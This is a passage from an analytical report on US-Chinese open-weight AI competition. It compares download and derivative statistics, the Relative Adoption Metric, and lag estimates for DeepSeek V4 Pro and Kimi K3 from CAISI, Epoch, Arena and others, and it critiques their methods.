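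Lambert also runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for better American open models, a case that a large Chinese lead helps. But Hugging Face's own figures also put China ahead. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026), and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* put the American share at 36.5 percent for the same period.

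That 4.5-point gap is much smaller than in Lambert and Brand's data, where Chinese models received about 62 percent of the year's downloads and American models 32 percent. This is probably because Hugging Face counted every kind of model, including older ones that people still use heavily. When Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted only downloads within a year of each model's release, the Chinese share for 2025 was higher, at over 45 percent. China leads in all three counts, but its margin depends heavily on how many old and specialised models they include.

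Cumulative totals also lag behind changes in use. Meta's Llama family was still second in Lambert and Brand's totals in March 2026, with 476 million downloads, although its share of open-model use on OpenRouter had dropped to zero in August 2025.

### Correcting for size and age

Small models get far more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run and test, and older models have had more time to collect downloads. Lambert and Brand correct for both with their Relative Adoption Metric:

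RAM = D / C₁₀.

D is a model's download count a given number of days after release. C₁₀ is the count for the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. The comparison uses seven size classes and seven ages, from one week to one year. The researchers chose the tenth-place model over the class average because one very popular model can raise that average about tenfold.

For example, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-place figure for its class was 500,000, so its score was 4.8. The table shows scores for some other models.

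| Model | Developer | Score after 7 days | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 17.0 | 11.0 after 60 days |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Alibaba | 10.4 | 8.8 after 60 days |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 5.9 | 7.4 after 90 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |

American developers look much stronger on these scores than in the raw totals. Lambert and Brand take the scores of the OpenAI and Nvidia models as a sign that American models are still relatively popular, but those two models have few strong rivals in their size class. In May 2026 GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads, the next model in its class had 6.1 million and the tenth had 3.5 million. Among models of one to five billion parameters, the tenth had 39.4 million.

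The metric compares models at the same age but on different dates. If many more people use Hugging Face in 2026 than in 2024, a new model will get more downloads in its first month, and so a higher score, than an equally attractive older one did. Lambert and Brand update the baselines every quarter, which helps only as newer models enter the comparison group. Early scores can also miss models that become popular slowly. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand monitored, but by May 2026 it had the fourth-highest total downloads in the largest size class.

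### Alibaba's three billion

In August 2026, Alibaba claimed that Qwen had 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives (models that others built from it). A day earlier, Hugging Face had published counts of 2.045 billion downloads and 151,448 derivatives in its summer report on open models, as TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out. Alibaba's download figure was 47 percent higher than Hugging Face's, and its derivative figure was about twice as high.

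The figures differ partly because Hugging Face counts only downloads from its own site, while Alibaba counts those from all platforms, including ModelScope, which it runs. Hugging Face also counted only downloads in 2026, while Alibaba's figure is a cumulative total, according to a *China Daily* article republished as CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). The Bloomberg report in Fortune instead gave the period as the past six months.

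The cumulative reading fits the other evidence better. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's downloads at 325 million in September 2025 and 942 million in March 2026, so the total was probably around 600 million at the start of 2026. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million gives roughly 2.6 billion, which leaves about 400 million for ModelScope and other sources. If Alibaba had meant six months, Hugging Face would account for about 1.75 billion at its monthly average, and other platforms would have had to supply about 1.25 billion.

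The number of derivatives depends mostly on what counts as one. In March 2026 Hugging Face put Qwen's derivatives at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model its maker had tagged as Qwen. Applying the same ratio to August's count of 151,448 gives about 268,000. Models on ModelScope could account for the rest of Alibaba's total, but Alibaba hasn't published a breakdown.

| Family or developer | Downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
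|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | About 58,000 |

Neither explanation changes which developer is first. On Hugging Face's count, Qwen had almost five times as many downloads as Google and nine times as many as Meta. Some news reports compared Alibaba's total of 3 billion across all platforms with Google's and Meta's counts from one site in one year, which made the lead look like seven times over Google and thirteen times over Meta.

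### Small and old models dominate

In August 2026, the site had almost three million models, and 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). About 86 percent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Among downloads from repositories that state a parameter count, 83 percent were of models with fewer than one billion parameters, and about 1 percent were of models with more than 100 billion. Some of the largest open-weight models have over a trillion parameters.

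No model published in 2026 was among that year's 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search program can find other sentences with a similar meaning, and it can't hold a conversation. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that it accounted for 9.1 percent of downloads in a sample of the 3,000 most popular models.

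Even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, about three-quarters of downloads went to models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A model that size can run on a good laptop and would rank far from the top of any capability index.

Downloads are therefore a very weak measure of who is at the frontier. Moonshot AI's best model ranked it third among developers on Epoch's index in September 2026, but Qwen's models had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot's. Hugging Face users can also "like" a model, and likes are closer to a measure of excitement about new releases. Only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded in 2026.

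### Whose models others adapt

Downloads and derivatives are more useful for showing which developers' models others build on. Someone who fine-tunes a model has usually chosen it over alternatives and tends to keep using it, because their training code, tests and other software have to fit it. Qwen-based repositories appeared at a rate of 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the Hugging Face report as quoted by Constellation Research.

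*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption produces improvements and tools that attract more users. Its evidence includes more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. But a derivative that nobody uses adds little to such a loop, and some are not substantial adaptations. The AI Wire counts 28,531 Qwen conversions to GGUF, a file format that lets people run compressed models on ordinary computers.

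Lambert and Brand excluded format conversions and counted only derivatives with more than five downloads, which filters out abandoned experiments. Qwen still led, as the base for 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024. Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent.

DeepSeek had 47 percent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, the only size range where Qwen doesn't have a clear lead. These models matter out of proportion to their downloads, because startups use them to build products that compete near the frontier. Interconnects cites Composer, a programming model that the American company behind the Cursor coding tool fine-tuned from a large Chinese model. Most American open-weight releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 also started from Chinese models, according to The AI Wire.

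### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

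Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb's heavy use might add only a few downloads to Qwen's total.

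The three cases show that some companies make serious commercial use of Chinese models, but not how common this is. The committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Investigators picked companies already known to use Chinese models. The $5,000 threshold is also low for a company of DoorDash's size, so some of its 25 families may play a minor part. Menlo's survey, in which open-weight models handled 19 percent of the tokens US businesses used, is a better guide to scale.

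The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer whose cheap network equipment was used across rural America until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that AI models could be harder to remove because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that Chinese developers are tightening their licences for large commercial users, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models.

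The comparison is weaker in some respects. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its developer later decides, so new restrictions would mainly affect future versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, but that model was embedded in a larger system. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They also worry that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss, a risk that doesn't depend on where it runs.

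The chairs also attribute much of the Chinese developers' progress to copying. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. If that is right, it changes who deserves credit for Qwen's abilities, but not how many companies have built on it.

In August, after the committees had written to DoorDash, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but the chairs' own findings support the warning about costs. They concluded that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on both price and performance.

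In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that if the United States banned open-weight models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and publish them, and they would reach American users with less oversight. Lambert reasons that training a strong model slightly behind the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of people. Lambert also expects American developers to start slowly regaining ground in downloads and derivatives from early 2027.

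## DeepSeek V4 Pro: how far behind the United States?

Chinese developers lead in downloads, but in spring 2026 the best American models were still more capable than the best Chinese ones. Analysts estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, was about two to eight months behind. The developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the model's size as 1.6 trillion parameters and describes it as the best open model to date.

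### Looking back and looking ahead

A model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier date when the leading group first reached the same score. If a Chinese model released in December matches a score that an American model first reached in April, the Chinese model's lag is eight months. Both dates are in the past, so the calculation needs no forecast.

How long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score is a harder question, because the answer depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the two quantities the backward-looking and the forward-looking gap, and notes that people usually mean the first. If both sides improve steadily,

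time behind = gap in points / leader's points per year

time to catch up = gap in points / follower's points per year.

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind, the leader gains 16 points a year and the follower gains 12. The follower is six months behind but needs eight months to reach the leader's current score. By then the leader will have gained almost 11 more points, so the gap will have grown.

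Labs release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. Analysts can measure the lag from the release of the higher-scoring model, for a shorter estimate, or from the release of the lower-scoring one, for a longer estimate. A third option, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth curve through each side's best models and compare the curves. This shows whether the gap is growing but hides sudden jumps by either side.

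### The lag on 1 December 2025

Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to calculate how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones on each day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available on that day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

On 1 December 2025, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a score of 145.3. The first American model to score clearly higher was OpenAI's o3, with 146.8, released on 16 April 2025. The lag was 229 days, or about 7.5 months.

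Qwen3-Max's score was very uncertain, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval, and for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had almost the same score but a narrower interval.

| Chinese model and score | First American model more than a point better | Lag on 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, best estimate, 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
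| Qwen3-Max, low end, 139.8 | Probably o1, December 2024 | Nearly 12 months |
| Qwen3-Max, high end, 153.2 | None yet | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, best estimate, 145.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, low end, 142.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, high end, 147.0 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.8 months |

Based on Qwen3-Max alone, the gap could be anything from zero to a year. Using Kimi K2 Thinking narrows the range to about four to eight months, which is probably closer to the real uncertainty. The table treats the American scores as fixed, although they are uncertain too.

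The one-point rule can also change the result considerably. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as equal to o3. The lag would then have been measured from xAI's Grok 4 in July and come to 4.8 months.

A lag measured in months grows every day until the follower releases a better model. An open-weight Qwen model reached 145.3 on 25 July 2025, 3.3 months behind o3. (Epoch's published minimum for the whole period is four months, perhaps because it used slightly different scores.) The best Chinese score then did not rise for four months, and the lag grew to 7.5 months. American releases during that time did not affect the lag, but they widened the gap in points from 2.2 to 8.7.

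Over the whole period from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch found an average lag of seven months, with a range from 4 to 14.

### CAISI's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

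CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. It weighted the domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks, which gives the weights in the table.

| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
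| Software | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
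| All | Combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

Two of the benchmarks are held out. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, but its 285 hacking challenges come from a platform run by Arizona State University.

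To combine the results, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, fitted to single tasks where Epoch's index uses totals for whole benchmarks. The probability that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function from Epoch's formula. CAISI then stretched the scale so that 200 points multiply a model's odds of solving any given task by three.

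GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro and scored 460 points higher, which makes its odds about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)).

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is uncertain by about 40 points either way, so the odds ratio is between 10 and 16. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro, so its odds are about three times as high.

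These odds apply to a single task, so the models' totals on a whole benchmark differ less. V4 Pro solved 46 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. With odds twelve and a half times as high, GPT-5.5 would have solved 91 percent, but it solved 79 percent. A benchmark includes some tasks that are easy for both models and others that are very hard for both, which brings the totals closer together. The formula also assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every kind of task, but V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics contests.

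CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. Its price for new input, $1.74 per million tokens, was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, but its output was cheaper, at $3.48 against $4.50. Recently processed and stored input cost about a fifth as much as it did with GPT-5.4 mini, which matters for agents because they reread the same material many times.

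### DeepSeek's own figures

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published scores imply that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out 2.6 and 1.6 months earlier, hence the figure of two months. DeepSeek's researchers reported a longer lag. On reasoning tests, V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they concluded that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In their private tests of agent work, it approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

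In DeepSeek's table, V4 Pro looks nearly level with Opus 4.6. It scored higher on eight of the 21 benchmarks that have scores for both models, including a test of factual knowledge (57.9 percent to 46.2 percent), and it trailed by 0.3 points or less on three others.

Most of CAISI's results agree with DeepSeek's. The gap between V4 Pro and the American models comes from three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The next table shows plain averages of CAISI's results for those three and for the other six.

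| Average score | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three benchmarks with large gaps | 76% | 56% | 41% |
| Other six benchmarks | 92% | 87% | 88% |

V4 Pro was level with a model less than three months older on the six benchmarks, but far behind on the other three. CAISI's weights give those three half of the total because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro is 20 percentage points under those weights, and would be about 14 if all nine benchmarks counted equally. CAISI's combined score comes from its statistical fit, not from these averages, so they only suggest how much the weights matter.

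It is still unclear which group of tests is the better guide. Scores on the mathematics contests run from 90 to 100 percent, which leaves little room to show a large difference between models. Scores on the three difficult tests are further from the maximum, but a result based on only three tests depends heavily on how well the testers ran them.

### The critics' case and CAISI's safeguards

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to all three. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cybersecurity test and estimated the rest statistically. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't examine it. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

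The objection to ARC-AGI-2 seems the weakest, because CAISI's scoring lowered the American models' results as well. The ARC Prize Foundation's official scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are 85 and about 69 percent, each roughly six points above CAISI's. The objection to the cybersecurity test is more serious, because one estimated score makes up a fifth of the total weight. Britain's AI Security Institute later judged open-weight models more favourably in this field. It found that they had narrowed the gap during 2026 and named V4 Pro as one of the strongest, as Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026).

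Brand and Lambert's broader complaint is that CAISI tested every model as an agent with the same simple tools and a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work inside richer software, such as Claude Code, where the models may do much better. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified are some evidence that the set-up affected V4 Pro more than its rivals. DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, whereas CAISI measured 74 and 79. Simple tools can't explain V4 Pro's larger drop, because DeepSeek's own set-up also had only a command line and a file editor. CAISI's limit of 500,000 weighted tokens per task may have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's. Brand and Lambert disagree about the size of the gap, with Brand placing the best open models closer to the closed ones.

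The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between the two countries while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. The US government does have an interest in a large gap, which can be used as evidence that its restrictions on chip exports are working. Chris McGuire makes that argument about V4 Pro in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek has the opposite interest, since a model that seems close to the frontier attracts users.

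CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 Pro did well. It ran the model on chips it rented itself, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, which avoids faults that an outside hosting company can introduce. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond (DeepSeek reported 90.1 percent, CAISI 90) to check that it was running the model properly.

The reproduced score is good evidence that V4 Pro answered questions normally, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the score is little evidence about the agent set-up, where the disputed results arose. Fixing the benchmarks in advance prevented CAISI from choosing them by their results, but CAISI still decided which domains to cover. It had also not yet published a full description of PortBench or of its own statistical method. A second team could resolve most of the dispute by running the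 full cybersecurity test and repeating the agent tests with larger budgets.

### Public and private benchmarks

Other estimates from the first half of 2026 cover groups of models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average 4 months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May. Independent researchers analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

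| Estimate | Models that follow | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores | V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | V4 Pro | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
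| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, public | Open-weight | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, private | Open-weight | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The study behind the last two rows uses a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, for example, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The study includes about 110 such measurements, from eight private benchmarks and nine public ones.

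Their figure for private benchmarks matches CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro, and their figure for public benchmarks lies within DeepSeek's range. Training aimed at public tests is the more likely cause of the difference. Saturation probably doesn't explain it, because a saturated benchmark has no new thresholds to pass and stops adding measurements.

The market for training material makes it easier to keep up on benchmarks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new practice tasks, and that developers close behind them, often in China, buy the same material later at a steep discount. If someone can build practice tasks that resemble a benchmark, Chinese developers can keep up on it. Lambert presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than American developers do, but thinks it would be naive to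 attribute all their success to this. Lambert adds that open-weight models are very far behind on unusual tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

Part of the lag on private tests may still come from how the models are tested. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro. Private tests are also not always fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and testers have run ARC-AGI puzzles on American models through their APIs. If this raised the closed models' scores, they passed the thresholds too early, which makes the lag look longer than it was. The first model to pass a threshold may also have done so by luck, and that model is more likely to be a closed one because testers usually run more of them.

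A company choosing a model for work that resembles public tests, such as routine software repairs, could reasonably assume V4 Pro is three to six months behind. For unfamiliar work, eight months is the better guess.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

The lag for open-weight models and the lag for Chinese models are separate measures, though writers often use one for the other. Most leading Chinese models, including V4 Pro, are open-weight, but some are closed. Qwen3-Max, the model behind the calculation for December 2025, is available only through an API. In earlier years, the best open-weight models were often American or European, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mixtral.

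The difference matters most for averages that begin in 2023. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release, which is the longest lag in Epoch's range for Chinese models. In its previous study, Epoch estimated the average open-weight lag between January 2023 and October 2025 at three months, less than half the Chinese average for almost the same period. In the independent analysis, counting only Chinese open-weight models gave nearly the same results as counting all open-weight models from July 2024 onward, but a notably longer lag before then.

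By spring 2026 the best models in the two groups scored about the same. In Epoch's May data, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2.

Most of the remaining gap between Epoch's four months and seven comes from different rules. In the Chinese study, two models count as equal if their scores are within a point. Epoch refits its index to many resampled versions of the data and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. This test is generous because a model can pass it with a clearly lower score. If Epoch had required a higher score, its average would have been six months.

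Under the one-point rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out on 20 April, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score in November. By the end of Epoch's study, on 28 May, the lag had grown to 6.3 months. Both lags are longer than the four months in Epoch's headline, and the second is close to the Chinese average of seven.

Epoch warns that its open-weight figure may be too low for two further reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the index leaves out models that American developers have not released. For instance, selected companies already had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when V4 Pro came out.

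V4 Pro had no score in Epoch's May data. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models needed 4.8 and 6 months to match two leading American models from late 2025, both shorter than CAISI's eight months.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is the most widely quoted comparison of the two countries. It states that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", based on their Arena scores, but does not estimate a lag in time. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of the Chinese score.

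Fortune (2026) wrote that China had "nearly closed its gap", and Caixin Global went further with the headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But expressing a gap as a percentage of Arena scores is meaningless, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By Arena's formula, a 39-point lead for the American model means that voters should prefer it about 56 times in 100.

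A 56 percent win rate is a modest lead, but fairly large for the top of this leaderboard. The best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of one another. DeepSeek's best model at the time, which was older than V4 Pro, was 79 points behind Anthropic's, equivalent to a 61 percent win rate for Anthropic's model.

"Closed" is also a poor description of the gap's history. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points on Arena, equivalent to a win rate of at least 85 percent. By February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, but a year later the American lead had grown to 39 points. Voters could barely tell the two countries' best models apart in early 2025, yet R1 reached o1-preview's benchmark scores more than four months after o1-preview did. Such a lag can go unnoticed in everyday chat on Arena.

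Stanford HAI's figures for open-weight models can cause the same confusion between a model's nationality and whether its weights are open. In March 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 49 Arena points behind Opus 4.6. Dola-Seed 2.0, a closed Chinese model, was ten points ahead of GLM-5, so using the open-weight figure for China would have overstated the American lead by about a quarter.

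## Kimi K3: one model under several measures

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, less than three months after DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4 Pro. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Its release renewed the argument about how far China was behind, and within days observers had put K3 anywhere from a few weeks to eight months behind the best American models.

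### First in front-end coding, third overall

K3 entered Arena's web development board in first place. Its preliminary score was 1,679, and it led in six of the seven kinds of front-end work, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Claude Fable 5 had led the board in June with 1,654. If Fable's score hasn't changed since then, voters would prefer K3's pages to Fable's about 54 times in 100.

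The Washington Examiner opinion article *China’s ‘open source’ AI isn’t a gift — it’s a Trojan horse* contrasted the six first places with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind. The two results aren't comparable, because the six categories are subdivisions of one vote on web pages, while CAISI's estimate covered five domains.

Artificial Analysis placed K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, the test of office software, with 53 percent. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on tasks from fields such as finance, health care and law, it scored 1,668, against 1,760 for Fable 5 and 1,743 for Sol. If the usual Elo formula applies, judges would prefer Fable 5's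 work to K3's about 63 percent of the time.

K3 was also cheap, but less so than some headlines suggested. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* gives its average cost per task as $0.95, about a third of Fable 5's $2.75 but only a tenth less than Sol's $1.06.

In Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agent work, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The results support the claim that K3 was near the frontier in coding, but not that it was better overall than Sol.

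Usage figures from K3's first weeks are little help. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported on 18 July that five Chinese models had the highest weekly token counts on OpenRouter, but K3, then two days old, was not among them. The next day Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it needed its computing power for existing ones. K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). Its early use therefore depended on supply as well as demand.

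### The claim that China had caught up

The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." On 18 July Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Shen quotes its main argument, that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks".

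*As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (Duncan) reports Fedasiuk's conclusion that if Chinese models kept improving in this way, the two countries would compete over deploying frontier AI instead of building it. On that view, the United States still has an advantage. Its export controls have not stopped Chinese developers from building strong models, but they limit the computing power available to run them. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions is an example of that limit. A few days later, Fedasiuk sounded less certain, telling Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that nobody "truly knows what's going on".

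K3's score on the Intelligence Index supports a lag of "a matter of weeks". It fell between the scores of Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

The result was very different on Epoch's index, where scaling01 used the few scores available to estimate K3 at 155.5, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Intelligence Index gave 58 percent of its weight to agent work and short coding tasks, which suited K3. Epoch's index includes more mathematics, and on the difficult FrontierMath test K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 also extended the two countries' trend lines, which showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch's.

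K3 fell further behind Fable 5 in Epoch's September data, although its own score rose to 157.3. Fable 5's score rose from about 160 to 162.5, which widened the gap from about 4.5 points to 5.2.

Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, so K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol on similar tests. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so it did not indicate a sudden leap. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated about eight months when considering only the quality of K3's first stage of training.

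### The joint British and American cyber assessment

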